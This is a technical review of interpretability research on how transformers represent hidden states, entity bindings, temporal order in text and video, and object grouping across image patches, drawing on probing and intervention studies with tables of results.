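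The update rule processes tokens one at a time, while attention processes them in parallel. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, found how a one-layer transformer approximates the rule in parallel. Attention treats each past token as separate evidence about the present state and adds up the contributions, with a token's weight shrinking by a constant factor for each step back. In one Mess3 network the factor was 0.55, so a token five steps back gets about 5% of the current token's weight. Across different inputs, these sums form a fractal of their own, and the small neural network that follows attention turns each sum into nearly the correct belief.

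In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) ran five independent hidden processes at once, rather than one, and merged their outputs into a single token. A joint belief over all combinations of states would need 3⁵ − 1 = 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs need two each, or 10. Eleven directions accounted for 95% of the variation in the transformer's activations, compared with 135 for a joint belief, and the five beliefs lay in nearly perpendicular sets of directions. When the researchers added noise that linked the beliefs, the transformer still learned separate beliefs first, and at higher noise levels its representation later expanded towards the joint belief.

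Keeping a separate belief for each part of the world looks like a natural basis for representing objects, although these parts are abstract processes, not things in a scene. Separate beliefs also lose information when objects depend on each other. If two balls are hidden behind two screens, one behind each, separate 50–50 beliefs about each ball's location don't show that finding one ball reveals where the other is.

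*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (2025) finds belief geometries in several kinds of network, not just transformers, each time in the most compact form that fits the data.

There is less evidence from language models trained on ordinary text. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, gave 12 such models sequences from 75 hidden Markov settings. The models' predictions approached the best possible ones as the context grew longer, but no single algorithm explained them in every setting. Some directions in the activations affected the predictions, while earlier layers contained relevant information that later layers bypassed. The researchers also trained a small transformer, whose output closely matched a linear prediction from only the last eight tokens. A belief-like state can therefore be a summary of a short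 recent window. Such a summary is enough when old evidence quickly loses its value, but it would fail for a ball that has been out of sight for a long time.

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched the language model Gemma-2-9B for triangles and similar shapes without knowing what the hidden states might be. Of 13 candidates, 5 predicted the next token better than any of their component features alone. Only one of these also steered the model's text better than randomly assembled groups, scoring 0.42 against at most 0.36. This candidate seemed to separate first, second and third person, but an automatic judge couldn't reliably recognise the second-person corner. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

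### Binding identifiers

To track objects, a language model must first bind together the names that belong together. After reading "Box R contains the rabbit. Box S contains the sock", for example, it must link the rabbit to Box R and the sock to Box S. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) used causal interventions to show that models attach a shared vector, called a binding identifier, to the activations of both members of a pair. Box R and the rabbit might carry identifier 0, and Box S and the sock identifier 1. To identify what is in Box S, the model retrieves the object with identifier 1. Feng and Steinhardt observed this mechanism in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

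Later work mostly treated the identifier as a pair's position in the list. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) shows that position works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle. There the models also rely on the word the object is paired with and on a direct pointer to the object itself. This mixture appeared in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. However, these tasks don't require a model to update an object's location, because the objects never move.

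### Updating the state or looking it up

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts in which things do move. Each text lists the contents of seven boxes, then puts, removes or moves some objects, and finally asks about one box. A model could revise a list of all seven boxes after every sentence. It could also wait for the question and then collect whatever earlier sentences bear on that box. Here is how the two strategies differ on one short text:

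| Sentence | Running state | Marks left for later |
|---|---|---|
| The apple is in Box 0 and the peach in Box 1. | Box 0: apple. Box 1: peach. | apple with Box 0, peach with Box 1 |
| Remove the peach from Box 1. | Box 0: apple. Box 1: empty. | peach removed |
| Put the peach in Box 0. | Box 0: apple, peach. Box 1: empty. | peach with Box 0 |
| Box 0 contains the … | apple, peach | apple, because the peach still has its "removed" mark |

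With the running state, the model gets the right answer by reading out the contents of Box 0, but with the marks it must also work out that the peach went into Box 0 after being removed.

Tang and colleagues trained a linear probe for each of 100 objects to predict which box, if any, the object was in. The probes used the activation of the last word before the answer. For objects mentioned in the text, the probes on CodeLlama-13B, an open model specialised in programming, were right less than 30% of the time, with chance at about 12%. Probes that predicted only whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90%, with chance at 50%. The earlier layers did not hold earlier states of that box, as they would have if the model had applied the changes one by one.

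These probes were linear, so they could have missed a running state in some other form, as the black-and-white probes did in Othello. But a more powerful decoder could work out the state itself instead of reading it from the model. *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) recovers the state of simple stories from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B with 98.1% accuracy. The same decoder scores 98.5% from the input embeddings of the current sentence, which the model has not yet processed, because the decoder can add up the events from sentence to sentence.

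The strongest evidence comes from how models remove objects. When a text says to remove the peach, CodeLlama attaches a "removed" tag to the word "peach", and this later holds the word back from the answer. Probes could read the removal both at the object's name and at the box number. But only deleting it at the object's name brought the object back into the answer, so the tag that matters doesn't depend on the box. Tang and colleagues predicted from this that models would fail in three situations, and then measured how often the object wrongly disappeared:

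| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
|---|---|---|
| The text removes the hat from Box 0, but the hat is in Box 3 | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes each contain a pill, and the text removes one | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes the peach and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

The case with two pills tests whether the model can tell apart two objects with the same name. The tag is attached to the word "pill", so removing one pill can make the other disappear as well. Deleting the tag restored the missing pill in about three quarters of the failures, which confirms that the tag was the cause. The larger model did better in all three situations and almost never lost the returning peach, so failures in one model don't carry over directly to a more capable one.

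The contrast with Othello-GPT probably comes from training. Every token in an Othello game depends on the board, so the model needs the whole board at every step. Predicting the next word in ordinary text rarely requires tracking the contents of seven boxes. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may not encourage a model to work out states before it needs them, and that explicit object names in the text further reduce the need to do so.

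Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, found the same late strategy when two boxes exchange their contents. Suppose Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the text swaps their contents and then asks about R. A model that kept a running state would now pair R with the sock. According to Oh and Demberg, the models keep the original pairs and use the swap only to direct the lookup. When the question names Box R, which has identifier 0, the swap redirects the search to identifier 1, which belongs to Box S, and the model retrieves the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it.

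They tested this by copying activations between versions of the text that differed in one detail, to see where copying changed the answer. Copying at the end of the swap sentence had a weak effect, and only for the box in question. Copying at the colon just before the answer had a stronger effect for all three boxes. If the model had already rewritten its whole state after the swap, copying at the earlier position should have worked about as well.

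The lookup depends on a small number of attention heads, which are separate attention calculations that run in parallel in each layer. In Gemma2-9B, 38 of the 672 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. One group of heads selects where to look. When Oh and Demberg replaced this group's attention pattern with one from a text that called for the first pair, the score for "rabbit" rose by 6.8. In a control text with different objects but the same pairing and swap, the new object's score rose by only 0.3, so these heads pass on a location rather than a word.

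Changing the identifier in the search also redirected Gemma2-9B to the other object, and changing it in both the search and the stored pairs largely cancelled the effect. This matching was much weaker in Gemma3-12B. In two Llama models, most of the effect came from changing the stored pairs, so the strategy seems to generalize across models better than the details of its circuit.

Both studies used short, artificial texts, and Oh and Demberg's main experiments had a single swap. Their finding that these models look things up late by default doesn't rule out a running state in models trained to keep one. A model that writes out the contents of the boxes after each step also has a kind of running state in its text. Tang and colleagues think this helps because the tags then have to last over shorter stretches.

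### Dates, weekdays and the order of events

A language model can also represent when something happened. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to read dates, such as the year a historical figure died, from the activations of Llama-2 models. The models learned these dates in training, so reading them doesn't show that a model can follow the order of events in a new text.

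As before, the probe direction affects whether an intervention shows the model using such a date. Emneby and colleagues took the names of 8,000 people born in the twentieth century and had Llama-2-7B complete the sentence "was born in 19…". They moved one person's activation along the birth-year direction to another person's value and checked whether the predicted decade followed. With an unpenalised probe, the mean squared error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalised probe reduced it to 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction optimised for steering. The model uses a birth-year direction, but even the best one they found moved the predicted decade only part of the way to the target.

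In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that language models arrange weekdays in a circle, and months too. Unlike years, which can lie along a line, weekdays repeat. A line from Monday to Sunday would put the two days six steps apart, even though Monday comes right after Sunday. If day k sits at the angle 360° × k/7 on the circle, adding two days means turning by about 103°, whatever the starting day. Intervening on these circles changed the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

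*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) looks for a direction in each attention head that sorts the passages of a text from first to last. It learns the directions from a document of random words, so they can't depend on a plot, and finds that they carry a good deal of order information in other texts. But this is the order in which a text mentions events, which can differ from the order in which they happen, and transformers already receive information about token positions. In "she left after locking the door", the locking is mentioned second but happens first.

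Texts in which the peach is removed and later returned to a box are a harder test, because the result depends on whether "remove the peach" or "put the peach in Box 0" comes last. CodeLlama-13B omitted the peach in 62% of these texts. Deleting the "removed" tag corrected only 24% of the failures, far fewer than in the other two situations. Tang and colleagues attribute this to order, since the model still has to determine which operation came later.

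Activations may also contain information about events that haven't happened yet. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) sorts 23,355 story events by whether something changes within a character, between characters or in the world around them. Using four models' activations at the end of one event, probes predicted the types of at least the next four events better than base rates did. However, much of this information was available from the text itself. The probes did better than predictors that had only the story so far when predicting the next event, but from the second event on, they didn't significantly outperform every one of them.

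## Temporal order in video models

A single frame often shows what is happening in a video. A still picture of a hand tilting a jug over a glass, for example, is enough to guess that somebody is pouring. To test whether a model is sensitive to the order of events, researchers therefore compare videos that contain the same frames in different orders.

Shuffling a video's frames breaks up every movement, and a model can detect the jumps without registering which way time runs. Reversing the frames is a stricter test of direction because neighbouring frames stay next to each other and everything moves as far and as fast as before. In the arrow-of-time task, a model classifies a short clip of an irreversible event, such as milk spreading through coffee, as playing forward or backward.

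Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ORDO*, define exactly when a label requires frame order. Let M(V) be the frames of a clip V with their order discarded. Two labels c and c′ require order if, for every question q,

P(M(V) | q, y = c) = P(M(V) | q, y = c′)

where y is the correct label. A model that receives only the unordered frames then can't do better than always giving the more common label. Reversing half of all clips at random satisfies this condition, because a coin toss decides the label. Many datasets fail it. If the clips of accelerating cars happen to be shorter than those of braking cars, for example, a model can tell the two apart by counting frames.

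### Which encoders register direction

Han and colleagues trained attentive probes for the arrow-of-time task on seven frozen encoders. The 169,000 training clips, about four seconds long on average, came from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos of people handling objects. They reversed half of the clips at random and took 16 frames from each. They then tested the probes on a separate benchmark of 424 three-second clips showing physically or causally irreversible events.

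| Encoder | Treatment of frames | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA, Huge version | together | 88.8% |
| V-JEPA, Large version | together | 85.0% |
| InternVideo2, first training stage | together | 81.1% |
| InternVideo2, second training stage | together | 49.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL's encoder | mostly separately | 50.7% |
| DINOv2 | separately | 50.0% |
| Qwen2-VL's encoder | mostly separately | 49.5% |
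| Human viewers | | 89.2% |

A probe on the larger V-JEPA encoder did about as well as people on clips from a different source than the probe's training data. The encoder's activations must therefore contain a fairly general signal of the direction of time, not just patterns specific to one dataset.

The scores of about 50% for the last three encoders are weaker evidence about those encoders than they seem, because the probe has no time codes. Ponbagavathi and Roitberg's results with DINOv2 suggest that separately processed frames may still contain enough information for a probe that is given their order.

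### How training affects direction

InternVideo2 fell from 81.1% to 49.5% between two stages of its training. In the first stage, the encoder learns to fill in hidden parts of a video, using the activations of other video models as targets. In the second, it learns to match videos with captions through contrastive training, which moves a video's activation closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions.

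When each layer is probed, accuracy in both versions starts near chance in the first layer, rises quickly from the fifth and gets close to the human level by about the fifteenth. After the 25th layer, the first-stage version keeps most of this accuracy, while the second-stage version drops to chance. A second-stage encoder with six billion parameters instead of one billion showed the same drop. The encoder therefore still computes direction after learning from captions, but the probe can no longer read it from the last layers. This is probably because recognising the objects and the general action is usually enough to pick the right caption, since the alternatives rarely include one for the same video in reverse.

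Training with captions also came last in Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling*. They compared V-JEPA models, which predict hidden activations, with VideoMAEv2, which reconstructs pixels, and with Google's VideoPrism, which combines contrastive training on captions with masked prediction. All the encoders had about 300 million parameters. An attentive probe learned to classify actions from each one, and the researchers then played the test clips backward. They calculated a directional score,

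DSCS = r × (1 − cos)

where r is the share of changed predictions that land on an opposite action, such as closing a fridge instead of opening it. The term cos is the cosine similarity between the activations for the forward and reversed clip, which is 1 if they point the same way. On Something-Something v2, the V-JEPA models scored 2.4 times as high as VideoMAEv2 and 9 times as high as VideoPrism. These are the results for a second dataset, EGTEA Gaze+, which consists of kitchen videos filmed from the cook's point of view:

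| Encoder | cos | r | DSCS | Telling opposite actions apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 0.367 | 0.798 | 0.505 | 67.8% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.366 | 0.771 | 0.489 | 66.0% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 | 0.482 | 0.811 | 0.420 | 63.1% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 0.565 | 0.609 | 0.265 | 56.8% |
| VideoPrism | 0.851 | 0.425 | 0.063 | 60.7% |

For V-JEPA 2, for example, the score is 0.771 × (1 − 0.366) = 0.489.

Both parts of the score have weaknesses. The cosine compares activations at the same position in the two clips, so the start of the forward clip is matched with the start of the reversed one, which shows the end of the event. Even an encoder that processed every frame separately would score well on this part whenever things in the clip moved. The other part, r, depends on an action classifier that was right for only 30% of VideoPrism's unreversed clips on Something-Something v2, compared with 70% for V-JEPA 2. When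 most predictions are already wrong, a changed prediction is weak evidence about whether the encoder represents temporal order.

The last column of the table avoids both problems. It gives the accuracy of linear probes on 17 pairs of opposite actions with the same object, such as taking and putting down a plate, where chance is 50%. The V-JEPA models are still ahead, but here VideoPrism beats VideoMAEv2. Activation prediction's lead therefore looks fairly secure, while the order of the other two methods depends on the measure.

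It is less clear why predicting activations should help. Alrasheed and colleagues suggest that V-JEPA learns direction because it predicts later parts of a clip from earlier ones. But V-JEPA's visible tubelets come from the whole clip, including the end, so it isn't trained to predict the future from the past alone. The amount of training data doesn't explain the lead either. The first V-JEPA learned from about 2 million clips and V-JEPA 2 from 22 million, yet their cosine values are almost the same on both datasets. The encoders also differ in resolution, clip length and type of training video, and the researchers present the objective as a contributing factor rather than a proven cause.

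They also tested whether the difference matters for prediction by attaching the same small predictor to each frozen encoder and training it to forecast the effects of a simulated robot's actions. One step ahead, the forecast moved the object in the right direction in 87% of cases with V-JEPA 2, 82% with V-JEPA 2.1, 77% with VideoMAEv2 and 70% with VideoPrism, the same ranking as for the directional score on Something-Something v2. Five steps ahead, all four were between 93% and 97%, so the advantage was limited to the smallest movements.

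### The projector bottleneck

In a video-language model, an encoder passes activations to a projector, which converts them into a smaller number of tokens for a language model that answers questions about the video in words. Information about playback direction can be lost at each step. When Han and colleagues asked such models whether clips were playing forward or backward, the complete InternVideo2 system was right 50.0% of the time, even after fine-tuning on the clips that had been enough to train the probes. Systems with the two Qwen encoders did no better. The best commercial model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 2025, reached 59.9%.

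The InternVideo2 system uses the second-stage encoder and a projector called a Q-Former. To separate the two possible causes, the researchers combined both versions of the encoder with three projectors. The encoder outputs a grid of 16 time steps by 16 by 16 positions, or 4,096 activations, which the projector reduces to 256 or 1,024 tokens. A Q-Former does this with a fixed number of learned queries, each collecting information from the whole grid. The other two projectors average neighbouring activations and pass the result through a small neural network. With 256 tokens, one keeps 4 time steps and 8 by 8 positions, while the other keeps all 16 time steps but only 4 by 4 positions.

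| Projector | First stage, 256 tokens | First stage, 1,024 tokens | Second stage, 256 tokens | Second stage, 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-Former | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% |
| Averages over time | 78.8% | 91.8% | 63.9% | 70.3% |
| Keeps every time step | 92.0% | 95.1% | 68.2% | 73.1% |

For the same number of tokens, it was always better to give up spatial detail than time steps. With the first-stage encoder, the difference was 13 points at 256 tokens and 3 points at 1,024.

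Han and colleagues conclude that the Q-Former disrupts temporal information. But their attentive probe also uses a learned query to collect information from the whole grid, and it scored 81.1% on the first-stage encoder, so a module of this kind can in principle pass on direction. The Q-Former may have failed because one round of training through a language model was not enough for it to learn which activations to collect.

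The table also shows that how well direction can be read depends on the method used to read it as well as the layer. The probe scored 49.5% on the second-stage encoder, but a fine-tuned language model read direction from the same encoder with 73.1% accuracy, so the information was still there in a form the probe couldn't use. In the first-stage encoder, the probe could already read direction near the 15th layer, but the language model stayed close to chance until it received activations from about the 25th.

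The final system combined the first-stage encoder, the projector that keeps every time step and the language model Qwen2.5-7B. After training on about a million general examples plus questions about forward and reversed clips, it scored 98.1%, while humans scored 89.2%. When the questions about direction were left out of training, the same system scored 50.7%. A suitable encoder and projector make information about direction available, but the language model still has to be trained to use it.

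This training only partly carried over to other tasks. Accuracy rose by up to 6.0 points on another benchmark, VITATECS, for questions about the direction of movement, and by up to 1.3 points on TVBench, a benchmark of questions that depend on time. On TVBench's questions about shuffled objects, the Qwen system's accuracy stayed at 34.2%. Recognising the arrow of time evidently doesn't enable a model to follow an object as it changes places.

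### How direction fades inside the language model

Models that receive some information about order may still not use it in their answers. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that described a candle as melting when the video was reversed and showed the candle building itself up. They also asked models to report faults in altered videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 91% of spatial changes, such as an inserted object, but only 31% of temporal ones, such as shuffled frames or a missing piece. Qwen2.5-VL-72B detected 56% of spatial changes and 3% of temporal ones, while people detected 93% and 97%.

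To find where information about playback direction is lost, they trained linear probes at six points in the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They used 1,300 videos, each in a forward and a reversed version, and kept both versions of a video together in either the training set or the test set.

| Stage | What the probe receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | all time steps, in order | 73.1% |
| Projector | all time steps, in order | 71.3% |
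| Language model, layer 3 | last visual token | 66.2% |
| Language model, layer 9 | last visual token | 67.9% |
| Language model, layer 18 | last visual token | 51.4% |
| Language model, layer 26 | last visual token | 53.0% |

The encoder's 73.1% seems to contradict the 50.7% that Han and colleagues measured for the encoder of the same model family. The difference probably arises because the linear probe receives the time steps in a fixed order, so it can detect a reversal even if the encoder has processed each frame alone. This encoder nearly does that, since according to Sethuraman and colleagues it blends neighbouring frames in pairs and passes no information between pairs. Its 73.1% therefore shows that the ordered frames contain enough information to work out direction, while V-JEPA's 88.8% shows that V-JEPA's encoder has already computed much of what the probe needs to do so.

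When frames are kept separate, the language model has to combine them, and it often fails. In another of the stress tests, models had to answer questions that needed more than one quarter of a picture. They saw the four quarters either side by side in one image or one after another as a video, where they had to use parts of the picture that were no longer in view. Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 4% of the time with the video and 48% with the single image. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40% and 76%, and people scored 84% and 96%.

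Within the language model, the probe always receives the same kind of input, so its accuracy can be compared fairly across layers. It falls from 68% to about chance between layers 9 and 18. The model may still have the information about direction, but in another token or in a form that a linear probe can't read. The 68% is also hard to interpret, because the probe reads the last visual token, which belongs to the last frame, and could be learning what the ends of videos tend to look like. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark lacks a single-frame baseline for its temporal tests.

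Shin, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Before It Fades*, looked at a different position, the last token of the question, from which the model produces its answer. They showed three models 50 videos forward and backward, with questions such as whether a person is moving downwards, and measured the divergence at each layer l,

d(l) = ‖h_fwd(l) − h_rev(l)‖ / ‖h_fwd(l)‖

where h_fwd and h_rev are the activations for the forward and reversed video. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2.5-8B, the divergence was small in the first layers, peaked somewhere past the middle and then declined. With the same videos but a question about whether the scene was indoors, or whether a week has seven days, the peak was much lower. The models therefore bring information about order to the answer position mainly when the question calls for it.

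The decline after the peak is weaker evidence of a loss. If the difference between two activations stays at 15 while their length grows from 100 to 200, the divergence halves from 0.15 to 0.075 even though nothing has been lost. The final layers also need only enough of a difference to choose between "yes" and "no".

Two interventions give more information. When Shin and colleagues blocked the last token from attending to the rest of the input, one layer at a time, the probability of the correct answer fell most near the peak. But this also cut off the question itself, so it shows where the model gathers what it needs in general. In the second intervention, they took the difference between the two activations at the peak and added it back in later layers,

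h′(l) = h(l) + β × (d(l) / d(peak)) × (h_fwd(peak) − h_rev(peak))

where β sets the strength. This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy on TempCompass, a benchmark of questions about time, from 73.4% to 75.6%. Subtracting the difference instead lowered accuracy by 36 points for questions about how an object changes and by 27 points for questions about the order of events. Questions about speed and the type of action, which have the same answer in reverse, changed by less than one point. The vector therefore affects answers in the way a representation of order should.

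The method may not generalise well as a remedy. Luan and colleagues found that it raised average accuracy over four benchmarks by 0.1 points for both Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3-VL-8B, and by 1.8 points for Molmo2-8B. Both studies tested Qwen3-VL-8B on TVBench, where Shin and colleagues measured a gain of 2.7 points and Luan and colleagues later measured a loss of 0.1.

Still, Luan and colleagues found the same kind of fading with probes, whose accuracy doesn't depend on the length of the activations in this way. They used 164 clips of objects that either speed up or slow down. In Qwen3.5-9B, a linear probe on the last token told the two apart with 83% accuracy at layer 4 and 60% at the final layer. When the model had to choose between the two answers, it was right 52% of the time. In Qwen3-VL-8B, probes on the video tokens reached 80% in the middle layers, but those on the last token never exceeded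 62%. With so few clips, each figure is uncertain by about 7 points, which is much less than these gaps.

After training on 4,000 artificial clips of moving objects, both models carried the information through to the last token, where probe accuracy reached 85% and 80%. The models themselves chose correctly 90% and 84% of the time. Probe accuracy on the video tokens rose by only 3 to 5 points, so training mostly made information the models had already computed available at the last token.

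Molmo2-8B's encoder processes each frame separately. Probes on the video tokens inside its language model reached at most 61% before training and 86% afterwards. Probes on the encoder's output, which training didn't change, stayed at 53%. A language model can therefore learn to compute changes over time from separately processed frames, so an encoder that combines frames is helpful but not necessary.

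It is unclear whether the models use the directions that these probes find. When Luan and colleagues removed up to 16 of them, the models' choices changed by at most 1.2 points, compared with 0.6 for random directions. Sixteen may be too few, because Joseph and colleagues needed 40 to 50 rounds of removal to erase information about the direction of motion from V-JEPA 2.

### Why benchmarks miss reversed frames

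Models that make little use of temporal order can still do well on video benchmarks. In *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models*, Xue, Luo and Grauman (2025) tested LLaVA-OV-7B on eight common benchmarks and found that shuffling or reversing the frames often lowered its accuracy only slightly or not at all. Some questions, such as what somebody is cooking, can be answered from a single frame. Others, such as which rooms somebody visits, require several frames but not their order.

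Accuracy is also a coarse measure, since it changes only when the model picks a different answer. Xue and colleagues therefore compare the probabilities that a model gives to the K possible answers for the forward video (p) and the reversed one (p̃):

TDS = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ / p̃ₖ)

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives the correct one a probability of 0.9 when the video plays forward and 0.6 when it plays backward. Its accuracy is the same in both cases, but the score is 0.9 × log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.4), or about 0.23. The score would be 0 if the probabilities were the same in both directions.

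TVBench, Vinoground and TempCompass had high scores, while NExT-QA, TemporalBench and VITATECS had low ones. A low score can mean that the questions don't depend on order or that the models don't detect it. To reduce this ambiguity, the researchers used the three of eight candidate models that were most accurate and most sensitive to reversal on TVBench. But a question would still get a low score if only a better model would use the order of events to answer it.

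Reversing the frames can lower a model's score more than shuffling them on a benchmark that depends on order. Luan and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-9B scored 56% on TVBench with the original frames, 38% with shuffled frames and 29% with reversed ones. A model that detects the reversed order will often choose the opposite of the expected answer, whereas it has to guess when the frames are shuffled.

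Training data, like benchmarks, can let a model get labels right without using temporal order. Luan and colleagues built a version of their artificial clips in which some labels could be guessed from other features, such as speed from clip length. After training on these clips, Qwen3.5-9B scored 66% on new clips whose labels required order. It scored 81% after training on clips without these shortcuts, and 49% before training on either set.

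Their control with shuffled training frames shows another way scores can mislead. It raised Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 4.3 points on TOMATO, a benchmark of questions about motion, although the training clips contained no usable information about order. After this training, the model answered "accelerating" or "decelerating" to 66% of questions about velocity, up from 9%, but only 55% of those answers were right. With ordered training frames, it gave these answers about as often, and 96% were right.

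### Speed, duration and elapsed time

Reversal tests can't show whether a model represents duration, because a reversed clip lasts as long as the original. Accordingly, in experiments by Shin and colleagues, questions about speed produced the smallest divergence between forward and reversed videos. The three models answered 59 to 67% of these questions correctly, and strengthening the difference between forward and reversed videos changed their accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points.

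The probes for speeding up and slowing down come closer to measuring time. To tell the two apart, a model has to compare how far an object moves in successive intervals. But because the frames are evenly spaced, it needs only the ratio between these distances, not the length of an interval in seconds. Counting repeated movements also requires tracking something over time, but the training by Luan and colleagues didn't help with this. Although their clips included movements repeated up to 12 times, accuracy on the repetition-counting questions in another benchmark, MotionBench, fell by 4 to 9 points. It also fell by 8 points after training with shuffled frames, so the drop had little to do with frame order.

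Frame spacing affects how well probes can read direction. When Han and colleagues trained their probes on clips averaging 9.6 seconds instead of 4, direction became harder to read. Each clip still had 16 frames, so the average gap between frames grew from about 0.25 to 0.6 seconds. They suggest that fast events were lost in the gaps, which would be a limit of the input and not evidence about an internal sense of duration.

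There is little direct evidence on duration and elapsed time. None of these studies trained a probe to read how many seconds an event lasted or how long ago it ended. Probing for a frame's position in the clip would be a poor substitute, since the models receive that position as input. A better test would use pairs of 16-second clips that are identical except that a lamp flashes once after 4 seconds in one and after 12 in the other. The final frames would have the same picture and frame number, so a probe on their activations could tell the clips apart only if the model had retained information about when the lamp flashed.

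## Which image patches belong to the same object

A vision transformer's internal state is one activation vector per patch, or per tubelet for video. It has no separate list of objects, so it represents a ball that covers twelve patches as twelve vectors. To represent the ball as one persisting object, the model must encode in those vectors that the twelve patches belong together, both within a frame and from one frame to the next.

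### The same-object probe

Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for this mark in image encoders. Their probe takes the activations x and y of two patches and outputs the probability that both belong to the same object. The linear form is

p = σ(w · x + w · y + b)

and the quadratic form is

p = σ((W₁x) · (W₂y) + b)

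where σ turns a score into a probability, and W₁ and W₂ are learned tables that shorten each activation to a few numbers. W₂ is the same as W₁ except that some rows have the opposite sign, so the order of the two patches doesn't matter.

The linear probe is at a disadvantage because whether two patches belong to the same object is another equal-or-different pattern, which no weighted sum of their features can separate. A quadratic probe can separate it by multiplying the two patches' features. For example, if a feature is +1 on every patch of one horse and −1 on every patch of another, the product is +1 for two patches of the same horse and −1 for two patches of different horses. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe did better than all the others from the middle layers onward.

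The test pairs came from ADE20K, a set of photographs with a label for every object. These are the quadratic probe's best results for each encoder:

| Encoder | Training task | Accuracy | Depth of best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Small | match different views of an image | 86.7% | 100% |
| DINOv2-Large | match different views of an image | 90.2% | 78% |
| DINOv2-Giant | match different views of an image | 88.8% | 77% |
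| Supervised | name the main object | 84.2% | 39% |
| CLIP | match images with captions | 82.9% | 65% |
| MAE | reconstruct hidden pixels | 76.3% | 13% |

Most pairs come from different objects, so always answering "different" scores 72.6%. MAE, the still-image counterpart of VideoMAE, scores less than 4 points above this baseline. Same-object pairs make up only 27.4% of the total, so even the probe with the top accuracy, 90.2%, could miss up to 36% of them.

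### Object or class

A probe might score well by recognising classes, since two patches of "horse" usually belong to the same horse. To check this, Li and colleagues trained another probe to predict the class of each patch separately, then calculated the probability that the two classes match. This method did worse than the quadratic probe, so the activations contain more than class information.

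One test image showed two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe separated the two identical cars, but towards the last layers it increasingly treated all the red cars as one object. A transformer can tell identical patches apart only by their position codes, and from about layer 21 of 24, position also became harder to read. So the encoder seems to separate identical objects by where they are, which is little help in recognising one of them after it has moved.

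To test whether the encoder uses this information, the researchers took the part of each activation that the probe reads at layer 18 and shuffled it among the image's patches. They then retrained simple classifiers to outline objects. The overlap between predicted and true outlines fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects and from 44.1% to 39.2% for classes. DINOv2's training loss rose from 0.618 to 0.675. When the researchers instead replaced that part with its average over each true object, the overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%, though this gave the model information from the labels.

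These results suggest that later layers use something the probe reads, but not necessarily the grouping. The shuffled part may also contain other features, and the study didn't shuffle an equally large random part as a control. Li and colleagues say they haven't established a causal link between binding and performance on other tasks.

### The distance limit

Two random patches of one object are usually close together, so a probe can score well without ever linking the two ends of a bus. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, measured how often the probe links two patches of the same object at different distances d, and fitted the curve

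P(same | d) = a × e^(−d/λ) + c

where λ sets how quickly the probability falls and c is the floor it approaches. For DINOv3 on COCO, another set of labelled photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond 15 patches, with λ at about 5.5 patches and c at 0.43. CLIP gave a similar curve. On ADE20K, the curves for small and large objects nearly coincided, so the limit depends on distance more than on size. Large objects suffer because more of their patches are far apart. The probe linked 97.5% of same-object pairs on objects of 2 to 4 patches and 61.6% on objects of 64 or more.

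The floor means that some binding doesn't depend on distance, and Singal attributes it to class. The probe was 12 to 13 points worse at separating two objects of the same class than two of different classes, even when the pairs were equally far apart. With a simple threshold on activation similarity, the gap was only 5 to 6 points. The evidence that the floor itself follows class is weaker, because it consists of the floor and the same-class gap rising and falling together over four layers in each of two models. The red cars also don't fit this explanation well, since the same-class gap in DINOv2 was largest halfway through the network and smallest at the end, where the probe had merged the cars.

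The probes may also contribute to the decay. Singal found it with three kinds of probe and concludes that it belongs to the encoder. But all three were trained on pairs that were not matched for distance, so each could have learned that nearby patches usually belong to the same object. *Objects as Addresses* (2026) reports that on COCO, nearness alone separates same-object from different-object pairs within a category with an AUROC of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance. That study therefore balances its pairs by offset. For each pair of patches on one zebra that are three steps across and one step down from each other, the test includes a pair with the same offset on two different zebras.

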